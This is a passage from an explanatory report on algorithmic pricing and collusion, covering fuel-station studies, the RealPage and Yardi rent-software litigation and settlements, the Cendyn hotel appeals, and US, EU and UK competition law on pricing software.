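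Byrne's 30% is close to the German figures, so the size of an increase is weak evidence of whether software or people produced it. The abstract for *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026), from a March 2026 seminar, describes firms making offers and counteroffers through prices and learning each other's strategies in the process. The Melbourne staff needed about five years to reach a stable arrangement. The German study cannot show whether software would need less time, because it covers only the first year or two after most stations adopted the software.

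The Australian competition authority sued Informed Sources and five retailers in 2014, and Coles left the platform under a settlement in December 2015. Informed Sources then collected Coles's prices by hand and kept supplying them to the other four retailers, so only Coles lost the ability to follow its rivals closely.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, measured what happened next using daily prices from every station on the platform. Margins rose by 5.9 Australian cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, an increase of roughly half in each case, and stayed higher for years. Coles began changing its prices less often than its rivals and lost a third of its market share. Its daily profits rose by only 4%, while its rivals' rose by 38–77%.

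This matches Brown and MacKay's account of a slow seller facing fast ones, which involves no threats. In Germany, adoption by only one of two stations had no measurable effect, perhaps because the difference in speed was smaller. Coles lost its detailed view of rivals' prices across its whole network, whereas a German station without the software could still look them up at any time.

The settlement was supposed to increase competition. In a later theoretical paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing one firm from such a platform may not stop the others from coordinating.

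### Slower prices and new inquiries

Tacit collusion developed among fuel stations in Perth even though Western Australia lets them set prices only once a day, a rule meant to help drivers compare prices. This suggests that fast repricing may not be the main problem. In *Learning to coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2016) used 15 years of prices from every station in the city to trace the collusion to a series of price experiments by BP, the market leader. According to Byrne, Perth's retailers reached their new arrangement much faster than Melbourne's because, with one price a day, they could not adjust prices back and forth over several hours.

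Germany introduced a partial version of this rule on 1 April 2026. Stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time, and a violation can cost them up to €100,000. Before that, prices changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. That is more than twice the nine changes a day in the 2016–2018 data.

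ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, a joint study by two German economic research institutes, found that petrol margins rose by about six cents per litre after the rule took effect, and by more at smaller chains and independent stations. The estimate is early and comes from a period when the war in Iran was disrupting oil markets, and the effect on diesel prices was too uncertain to measure. One likely reason for the rise is that price cuts became riskier, since a station that cuts its price at 1pm cannot raise it again until noon the next day. The rule also still allows software to match a rival's cut within minutes, which was the behaviour that looked most suspicious in the earlier German data.

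The same package of laws lets the German competition authority base an inquiry on a conspicuous gap between a company's prices and its costs, which the company must then justify. According to the law firm Steptoe, the authority sent its first requests for information under the new rules on 9 April. The authority can find in such an inquiry that margins are too high without establishing how a person or program set the price.

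Carscoops' *AI Used To Rig Prices At 1,700 California Gas Stations, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that software was used to rig prices. The allegation is so far unproven. Norway's competition authority, by contrast, believes the large fuel chains coordinate tacitly by watching each other's prices. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* (2026) reported in September that prices there typically jump once or twice a week, and then the stations follow each other back down. The authority has not finished its analysis, and the industry association says competition is strong.

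## What did the rent-software cases show?

The researchers who studied German petrol stations had to guess which stations used pricing software, and could not tell whether rivals shared a supplier. With American apartments, there is little doubt about the supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. Its products cover about 4.2 million homes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). That is roughly a tenth of all rentals in US metropolitan areas, and a much larger share of those in big apartment buildings. Tenants, the Justice Department and several states have accused RealPage and its customers of using the software to push up rents.

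This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with RealPage as the hub. The simulated sellers in earlier sections each ran their own algorithm and saw little more than prices and their own sales. RealPage, by contrast, received confidential data from many competing landlords and sent recommendations back to all of them. Its software could therefore have produced high rents by working out the best rents for its customers as a group, without learning to punish price cuts. Whether it did so is the main economic question in these cases, and no court has answered it.

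### From lease records to a recommended rent

RealPage has sold three such products. YieldStar is the oldest of its own, and AI Revenue Management (AIRM) followed in 2020. Lease Rent Options (LRO) came from a competitor, whose product RealPage bought in December 2017. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the department's settlement with RealPage, describes how AIRM and YieldStar worked:

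1. Landlords keep their leases and accounts in property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite. RealPage pulled data from these systems, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.
2. RealPage used the pooled data to train its models. AIRM has one model that predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a home in a particular building, and two that predict whether a current tenant will renew.
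3. When a landlord needed prices, the software combined the models' predictions with data on that building and its competitors. It then recommended a rent for each floor plan and a price for each unit.
4. The landlord accepted the recommendation, or overrode it.

LRO worked differently because landlords typed in the data on competitors themselves. Those data could be public, but the Justice Department writes that they sometimes included confidential information.

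The department also objected to several rules in AIRM and YieldStar, which it said tended to push rents up. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. RealPage could also lower a building's target number of leases, which makes the remaining homes look scarcer and raises their price.

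Fortune (2025) and RealPage both point out that landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. But the Justice Department alleged that RealPage pressed them to turn on automatic acceptance and made it tedious to refuse recommendations. A manager who rejected a price in AIRM had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers accepted 80–90% of recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret, because managers would also accept most recommendations from software that simply gave each of them good advice.

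Competing landlords also met at RealPage user events and, according to the department, discussed pricing strategies and confidential market trends there. The department quotes RealPage and landlords using the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" about the software. If these allegations are right, some of the coordination took place between people, and reading the code would not reveal it.

### Whose customers does the software count?

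In its published description of the software, RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that the software uses anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive renters are to price. That sensitivity depends on how many landlords raise their rents. If one building raises its rent, tenants can move to a neighbouring building, but if all of RealPage's customers raise their rents together, tenants have fewer cheaper places to go. RealPage's description leaves open which sensitivity the software estimated, and Calder-Wang and Kim write that it is unclear whether the software used the demand facing each landlord or the demand facing all of them as a group.

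The elasticity of demand is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses when it raises its rent by 1%. For a landlord that sets its rent independently, the most profitable markup over cost, as a share of rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity. Calder-Wang and Kim put the elasticity for a typical building at 3.26, so by this rough calculation the markup is 30.7% of rent.

Now suppose that 100 tenants leave because of a rent increase. By Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates, about 79 of them move to homes outside the data, which cover mostly large, professionally managed buildings, and 21 move to other buildings in the data. If a quarter of those 21 choose a building with the same software, about five of the 100 tenants stay with the group. Software that maximised the group's profit would not count those five as lost, and the markup would become

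1 / (3.26 × (1 − 0.05)) = 32.3% of rent

The difference is 1.6% of rent, or about $27 a month on a rent of $1,700. It grows as more buildings in a neighbourhood use the software.

The same figures may explain why landlords might accept such recommendations without any threat. If the elasticity is the same at all rents, a landlord that went back to its own best rent while the others kept to the recommended rents would raise its profit by only about 0.2%. Few managers would notice a gain that small, and it might not be worth the effort of overriding the software.

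### Testing for coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim used rents and occupancy to try to find out which of the two calculations the software's users were following. Their annual data on large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas ran from 2005 to 2019, when it covered 37,216 buildings. They identified adopters by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media, and found that about a quarter of the buildings had pricing software by 2019. Their counts are close to RealPage's own.

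The main difficulty is that software can raise rents in a boom without any coordination, just by responding to demand sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing, and they found strong evidence of it. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty homes than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty homes. Coordination cannot explain the lower rents in the recession, but either coordination or responsive pricing could explain the higher rents in the recovery.

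Comparing neighbourhoods helps to separate faster pricing from coordination. If the software only made landlords quicker to respond to market conditions, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. Calder-Wang and Kim instead found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Rents and occupancy in buildings with YieldStar did not vary significantly with the share of neighbours using LRO, or the other way round. This pattern is consistent with each product coordinating its own users, but it could also arise if costs happened to be higher in neighbourhoods where the software was common.

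Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a model of how renters choose homes in ten cities, and used it to compare the theory that landlords maximise their joint profit with the theory that each maximises its own. Each theory implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives an estimate of the landlord's costs. If a theory is right, the estimated costs should not depend on things that affect only the markup, such as how similar the competing buildings are. The test compares how badly each theory fails this requirement. A positive result means that joint profit maximisation fits better, and a result above 1.96 is statistically significant.

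| Users of | Period | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| YieldStar | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| Both products, treated as one group | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

Before the merger, the rents charged by each product's users looked more like those of one large landlord than those of many small ones. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other. The weaker result after 2017 is consistent with RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate, although partial coordination still fitted the data significantly better than no coordination.

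The paper estimates that coordination raised the markup by an average of $25 per home per month in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009. Across 4.2 million homes, that comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of $1.5 billion, which does not match its monthly figure. If RealPage had fully merged the two groups of users, the average increase would have been $53.

This is the best evidence on rents, but it has important limitations. The test can show only which of two theories fits better, and both may be wrong. The data end in 2019, before AIRM existed. The result for LRO is nearly as strong as the one for YieldStar, even though LRO did not automatically draw on competitors' lease records. If pooling confidential data raised rents, one would expect a clearer difference between the two.

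Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, and they list several ways it could have produced such rents. RealPage could have programmed it to maximise joint profit, or learning algorithms could have arrived at high rents by themselves. The software could also have underestimated how sensitive renters are to price, for example by leaving out competitors' responses, as Baek and colleagues' simulated sellers did. A court would view these possibilities very differently. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to distinguish rents that better information alone could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by punishing price cuts.

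### The White House estimate

In December 2024, President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published a much larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. The council estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings with RealPage software an average of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The paper calls this a lower bound because other landlords probably raised their rents too when RealPage's customers did.

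The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) calculates what coordination through the software would cost. It assumes that the software coordinated rents, citing an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, and does not test this. It takes that draft's elasticities, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings together, and assumes that elasticity falls in a straight line between them as the coordinating group's market share grows. A group with a quarter of the market would then face an elasticity of about 4.08. Its markup would rise from 20.9% to 24.5% of rent, an increase close to the Council's average of 4%.

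Calder-Wang and Kim have since lowered both elasticities, to 3.26 and 1.30. With the new figures, the same formula would make the Council's estimate larger, so old inputs do not explain why it is nearly three times their $25 estimate. Higher rents in 2023 explain a little of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the straight line, which ignores which buildings renters move between. The $25 estimate uses the full pattern of moves, so it is more reliable.

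### Could the software lower rents?

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, quoted by ProPublica, says the company thinks its use of data has reduced both rents and vacancies and has helped competition. Calder-Wang and Kim's results support this for the recession but not for the recovery, when the software's users had higher rents and more vacancies than other landlords.

*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the efficiency argument. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Apartment buildings are usually almost full, with average US occupancy at 94.3% in February 2026, and a full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby. They argue that landlords therefore already compete less for each other's tenants and have less to gain by coordinating. They think this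 explains why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only about 1.5% of rent, when cartels typically overcharge by more than 10%.

They also argue that sharing data can increase competition. A landlord who can see that a rival has many empty homes has a reason to cut its own rent, and the rival will then cut its rent too. Better forecasts should also lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to keep a home empty while waiting for a tenant who will pay more.

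These effects are plausible, but they come from a theoretical model and computer experiments, not from RealPage's customers. The argument about data also assumes that each landlord uses the information to compete. If the software used the same information to maximise the group's profit, it would not cut one landlord's rents because a rival had empty homes. An effect of 1.5% is small for a cartel, but it would have cost renters over a billion dollars a year.

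The Justice Department said one landlord told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Nobody can tell how much of that increase came from the software without knowing what similar buildings charged over the same months.

### What RealPage agreed to change

ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage in October 2022, and tenants soon began to sue. The Justice Department and eight states filed a civil complaint against RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants. Together the landlords operated more than 1.3 million homes, according to the Justice Department. The department had ended a separate criminal investigation in December 2024, according to RISMedia (2025).

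The complaint alleged that the landlords and RealPage had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data, that they had unlawfully agreed to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. The alleged agreements were the contracts that each landlord signed with RealPage, knowing how the software worked, so the first two claims do not depend on a secret meeting at which landlords fixed rents.

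RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. The settlement needed a judge's approval, but RealPage agreed to follow its terms in the meantime.

| Part of the software | New limit |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | The landlord's own data and public data only, with two exceptions |
| Confidential data used to train models | At least 12 months old, and not from a lease still in force |
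| Local detail in the models | No finer than a state in the three existing AIRM models, and none at all in new ones |
| Price floor and ceiling | Recommendations may go below the floor by the same percentage as they may go above the ceiling, and the landlord sets the percentage |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord chooses its own settings, and RealPage may not reward or require acceptance |
| Rule for floor plans at target occupancy | No use of competitors' data |
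| Target number of leases | No artificial reductions |

One exception is for buildings that have less than two years of records and whose owner has no comparable building to take data from. For these, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing buildings. The other exception lets RealPage keep using some results of market surveys done before 30 September 2024, in which it and landlords collected competitors' data by phone or email. It may not carry out new surveys.

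The limits on training are stricter than the 12-month rule suggests. RealPage may not treat a lease as expired until the data are 16 months old, unless it knows otherwise. It also may not train models on rents, except for renewal offers, which one of the AIRM models needs to predict whether a tenant will accept.

RealPage must also stop discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The department can read the software's code and demand documents on how RealPage trains it. The settlement lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

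These terms, which cover data and features, should make it much harder for RealPage to coordinate local rents using confidential information, but they may not be enough to make rents competitive. Baek and colleagues' simulated sellers used only their own prices and sales, as RealPage's software now mostly must, and their prices still drifted upwards because their histories had moved together. Landlords whose rents have risen and fallen with their neighbours' for years have similar histories. Doane and colleagues object instead that the settlement removes the up-to-date local data that would let landlords compete harder. No published study has yet compared rents before and after the change.

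### Settlements with states and tenants

Most of the landlords in the federal case have settled too. Cortland settled with the Justice Department in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December, according to the department's list of filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. Law360 reported in *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* that Willow Bridge settled in the summer of 2026.

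The states negotiated separately. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed in November 2025 to pay nine states $7 million (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord*, 2025). It also agreed not to use software that draws on competitors' confidential data, and to accept a monitor if it uses outside pricing software that has not been certified. The Real Deal (2025) reports that the ban covers competitors' occupancy levels, signed rents, discounts and software settings, but not information anyone can find online. LivCor agreed to pay the same nine states another $7 million in June 2026 and has stopped using RealPage's software, according to Multifamily Dive.

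The District of Columbia brought its own case. It settled with two landlords for $1.4 million in June 2026 (Brown, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, 2026) and with two more for $9.3 million in September.

The largest payment by far goes to tenants. Their lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and managers became a single class action in a federal court in Tennessee. The settlements create a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented a home in a building with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The court gave final approval in a 15 October 2026 filing, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

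The settling defendants deny all wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The site's list of settling defendants includes dozens of landlords but not RealPage.

The size of the fund reflects each side's view of its chances at trial as well as the rents, so it doesn't measure the harm. Spread over 4.2 million homes, the fund comes to about $86 each before legal fees. If coordination really cost $25 a month per home throughout those seven years, the fund would repay about 4% of the loss, even though tenants who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. But a landlord may also pay to avoid a long trial that it expects to win.

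### What a trial would have had to decide

The tenants' case had already taken a turn that made evidence on rents more important. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its effects. For most other agreements they apply a "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The Tennessee court chose the rule of reason, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026). It noted that the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had not handed over all control of their prices, and had no way of enforcing the alleged conspiracy. It also considered this kind of pricing too new to condemn automatically. (The next section covers rulings on other pricing software.)

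A trial would therefore have needed to settle whether the arrangement raised rents. Experts for the two sides could have used RealPage's records of each recommendation, and of whether the landlord accepted it, to answer questions that Calder-Wang and Kim could not. For example, they could have recalculated past recommendations without competitors' data or checked which elasticity the software used. The settlements ended the tenants' claims against those landlords before a court weighed any such analysis.

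More is known about how the software worked than about its effect on rents. RealPage confirms that the software used rent data from many sources to estimate demand and then recommended prices to individual landlords. The Justice Department's account of the floor, the ceiling and the other rules is more detailed, but RealPage has neither admitted these allegations nor had to answer them at trial.

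Law360 reported in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* that RealPage had argued its federal settlement left the states nothing to sue over. On 2 October, the Illinois Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) that the court had refused to dismiss the states' case. Unless the states also settle, their case could be the first in which a court examines whether RealPage's software priced for each landlord or for all of them together.

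## When is algorithmic coordination illegal?

Most American lawsuits over pricing software, including those against RealPage, rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 competition law. It forbids every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts read those words to require an agreement between at least two parties. A seller that independently sets a high price does not violate section 1, no matter how much its buyers lose.

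Anyone who sues over pricing software has to show that there was an agreement. That is easy if managers made a deal and used software to carry it out. It is harder if competitors only bought software from the same supplier, and courts are still working out what a plaintiff has to show in such cases. If separate programs learned to charge high prices without any contact, there was probably no agreement.

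### Why parallel high prices are not enough

Direct proof of an agreement, such as an email, is rare, so courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that competitors may move their prices together because each is independently trying to do well in the same market. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", which point towards an agreement. The court lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

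In a market with few sellers, the first two of these may prove little. The Third Circuit acknowledges that such sellers may hesitate to undercut each other because rivals would notice and cut their prices too. Economists would call this tacit collusion, and it is lawful without an agreement. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated would be acting lawfully under this reasoning, because they exchanged no assurances and saw only each other's prices.

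Judges and economists can mean different things by "tacit". Judges sometimes call an agreement tacit when nobody put it into words, but they still require a shared commitment to a common plan. Economists use "tacit collusion" to include coordination without such a commitment.

### Managers who agree and let software do the work

In 2015, the Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, with fixing prices. Topkins and other sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters and adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. Topkins wrote code that made the software set prices according to the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. A year later, Britain's competition authority fined the online seller Trod £163,371 in a similar poster case.

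Neither case needed new law. The agreement was illegal when the sellers made it, and the software only carried it out. Finding a rule such as "do not undercut this rival" in the code could help prove such a case, but the same rule would be lawful if a seller had chosen it independently.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), American competition authorities have argued that competitors can break the law by jointly using an algorithm for recommended or starting prices, even if they then charge different final prices. The authorities also argued that competitors can break the law without dealing with each other directly, if a supplier proposes a joint plan and each competitor knowingly joins it.

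### The same hotel software in two appeals courts

Two lawsuits about Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates to hotels, tested how far that argument goes. Guests who had stayed on the Las Vegas Strip brought one, and guests who had stayed in Atlantic City brought the other.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas hotel guests' case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The guests had alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn private data on its prices and occupancy, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. They had also dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations.

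That left only the claim that many separate software licences, followed by higher prices, together amounted to a restraint of trade. The judges rejected this claim because a licence obliges a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but does not limit how the hotel competes. They compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests like. If guests like to sleep late, every hotel might start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to win the others' customers.

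The Ninth Circuit left several questions open. The judges wrote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data between hotels. They warned that hotels could still be liable if they had agreed with each other to accept recommendations they were free to reject. They did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it independently hands binding pricing decisions to an outside company. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

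Three months later, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. It was the first federal appeals court to let claims of this kind survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible.

Private data made the main difference. The trial judge had dismissed the case partly on the ground that the guests did not allege that the hotels' data "are pooled or otherwise commingled" (ruling quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The Third Circuit found that the guests had alleged this. According to the complaint, the software continuously processed each hotel's private prices and occupancy "along with" those of its competitors, and every hotel knew this. The court added that plaintiffs cannot be expected to explain how secret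 software works before they could examine it.

The hotels replied that they had the final say over their prices. The guests alleged that this freedom was limited in practice, because only selected staff could override a recommendation and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. They also alleged that hotels accepted 90% of recommendations. The judges found that this supported an inference of agreement, but thought a claim might well fail if hotels routinely departed from the recommended price.

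The acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself. The Las Vegas guests cited the same figure, and the Ninth Circuit pointed out that a hotel might follow advice simply because it trusts the advice.

The hotels had also adopted the software at different times over 14 years, which suggests they did not decide jointly. The Third Circuit thought this might not matter, because the alleged conspiracy was to use the software together from 2018, and a program that learns from its data could begin to coordinate prices only once enough competitors were supplying their data.

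The two courts also read similar economic evidence differently. In Atlantic City, the hotels' combined room revenue allegedly rose by about 22% between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell by 8%. Casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. In 2017, casinos brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue and rooms only 11%. The Third Circuit concluded that a hotel would keep rates high while its rooms emptied only if it knew its rivals would do the same, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

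Another possible explanation is that the software showed each hotel it had been charging too little for its rooms. The Las Vegas guests had likewise complained of a shift from filling rooms to maximising profit, and the Ninth Circuit answered that firms are supposed to maximise profit. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rent software can raise both rents and vacancies in a boom without coordination, which is another reason for caution. The guests now have to support their allegations with evidence.

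The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Third Circuit decided whether the Atlantic City hotels had plausibly agreed with each other, a claim the Las Vegas guests had abandoned. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different results mainly to allegations of pooled private data.

The International Center for Law & Economics had warned the Third Circuit that petrol stations might break the law just by using spreadsheets with the same formulas. The judges replied that spreadsheets do not collect rivals' secrets. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could legally do the same job. If it is illegal for Bob to gather confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell each one what to charge, it is probably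 illegal to use software to do so.

### What Yardi's source code settled

Two other lawsuits concern Yardi Systems, a RealPage competitor whose rent software is called Revenue IQ (formerly RENTmaximizer). In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state case, tenants alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords gave Yardi confidential data knowing that it would use the data to calculate their competitors' rents.

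Yardi and the tenants suing it agreed to investigate first how its Revenue IQ software used customers' data, and Yardi gave the tenants the source code. The code showed that Revenue IQ could not use the rents one landlord entered to recommend rents to another. Judge Michael Markman decided the case on that evidence, in an order included in the Superior Court of California, County of Alameda's *Final Judgment* (2025).

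Revenue IQ did use some information about competitors. A landlord typically chose three to five comparable buildings for each type of unit, and the software could take their rents into account. Yardi had collected many of those rents by having its staff phone landlords and pose as prospective tenants. Judge Markman called this "the exact opposite" of the alleged deal, because Yardi was taking the information without the landlords' agreement. Another feature predicted how many homes would be empty in 30 days by applying nationwide trends to a building's own data.

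The tenants then argued that the source of the data did not matter. They said Yardi had invited landlords to adopt a common algorithm to avoid competing on price, and the landlords had accepted. Judge Markman found no evidence of an agreement between landlords, and ruled that adopting the same software is not a violation in itself. In October 2025 he granted summary judgment to Yardi and two landlords, which ended the claims against them without a trial.

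Reading the code showed whose data the program used. It did not show whether the recommended rents were competitive, but the court did not need to know that, because without an agreement even very high rents would have been lawful.

The federal case over the same software, *Duffy v. Yardi*, has gone better for tenants. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle refused to dismiss it. He noted that Yardi had advertised the software as a way to increase rents and that, according to the tenants, it worked as advertised only if every landlord shared confidential data (Holland & Knight, 2024). Landlords who accepted such an offer could be joining a common plan. In March 2026, he dismissed some out-of-state landlords because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Multifamily Dive).

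In October 2026, the judge largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the tenants seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The ruling allows more fact-finding before the court resolves the arguments, so it does not mean the federal court has rejected the Californian reading of the code.

Across these cases, plaintiffs do much better when they can point to pooled private data. Pooling is a sensible clue to an agreement, since a firm would rarely give competitors its secrets without expecting something in return. It is a less reliable test for harm, as Calder-Wang and Kim's similar results for LRO and YieldStar suggest. A supplier could also use public rents to work out the most profitable prices for its customers as a group.

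### New laws in California and New York

The governors of California and New York signed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition statute, and covers every industry, while New York's law covers only housing.

| | California (AB 325) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data | Software that collects prices, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms |
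| What the law forbids | Using or distributing the software as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price | Supplying the software to help landlords avoid competing, or knowingly or recklessly following its recommendations |
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 15 December 2025 |

Neither definition is limited to confidential data. Revenue IQ uses the rents of comparable buildings, so it could count as a common pricing algorithm in California even though Yardi obtained those rents by telephone. A plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

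AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a lawsuit, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. The change would probably not have helped the tenants in *Mach*, whose case failed at a later stage because they had no evidence of an agreement.

New York's law goes further. It treats a landlord that knowingly follows such software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never dealt with any other landlord. RealPage challenged the law in federal court as a restriction on speech, arguing that recommending a rent is a form of advice.

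A judge in Manhattan has granted RealPage a preliminary injunction against New York's rent software law, which blocks enforcement while the case continues. The judge thought the company only "marginally" likely to win its free-speech argument, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reported in October 2026 that the state's attorney general had asked the court to reconsider. RealPage opposes that request, and the injunction covers only part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

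If the free-speech argument succeeds, it could threaten other laws that ban the recommendations themselves. AB 325 is probably safer, because it targets agreements and coercion. Fortune reported that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have also passed ordinances against rent-setting software.

None of these laws clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. California's law applies only to shared pricing methods, and New York's applies only to software that gathers data from several landlords.

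### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law prohibits both agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. This is somewhat broader than the American rule, but it still requires some contact or shared understanding. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In a 1993 case on wood pulp, it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

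The court applied these rules to shared software in its 2016 *Eturas* judgment. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they objected publicly, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. Receiving the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew of it.

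The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its algorithm, which remains under its control much as an employee does. They also warn that competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly, through a shared tool. But holding each firm responsible for its program's actions does not make two programs' independent responses an agreement.

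British law has a similar prohibition, and the UK authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2014, its predecessor found that the three largest cement producers were coordinating and required one of them to sell a plant, without having to prove an agreement. Germany's authority gained comparable powers in 2023. These powers are the most direct way to deal with autonomous tacit collusion under existing law, though an authority still has to show that competition is not working.

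### Should the law cover programs that learn to collude?

If only agreements are illegal, a firm that replaces its managers with software might earn a cartel's profits without the legal risk. The case for extending liability beyond agreements is strongest if programs can reliably learn to collude in real markets, which nobody has yet shown.

One of the reasons for requiring an agreement is also weaker when software sets prices, because a court can examine a program but not a manager's thoughts. Harrington therefore proposes making certain kinds of pricing programs unlawful.

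The standard reply is that a court would not know what to order a firm to do instead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in a 1988 case how anyone could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Competition depends on sellers noticing each other's prices and trying to beat them. The Ninth Circuit made a related point about hotels, writing that the law does not require a business "to turn a blind eye to information" just because its competitors have it too.

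Ignoring rivals might not even lower prices, as Baek and colleagues' simulations showed.

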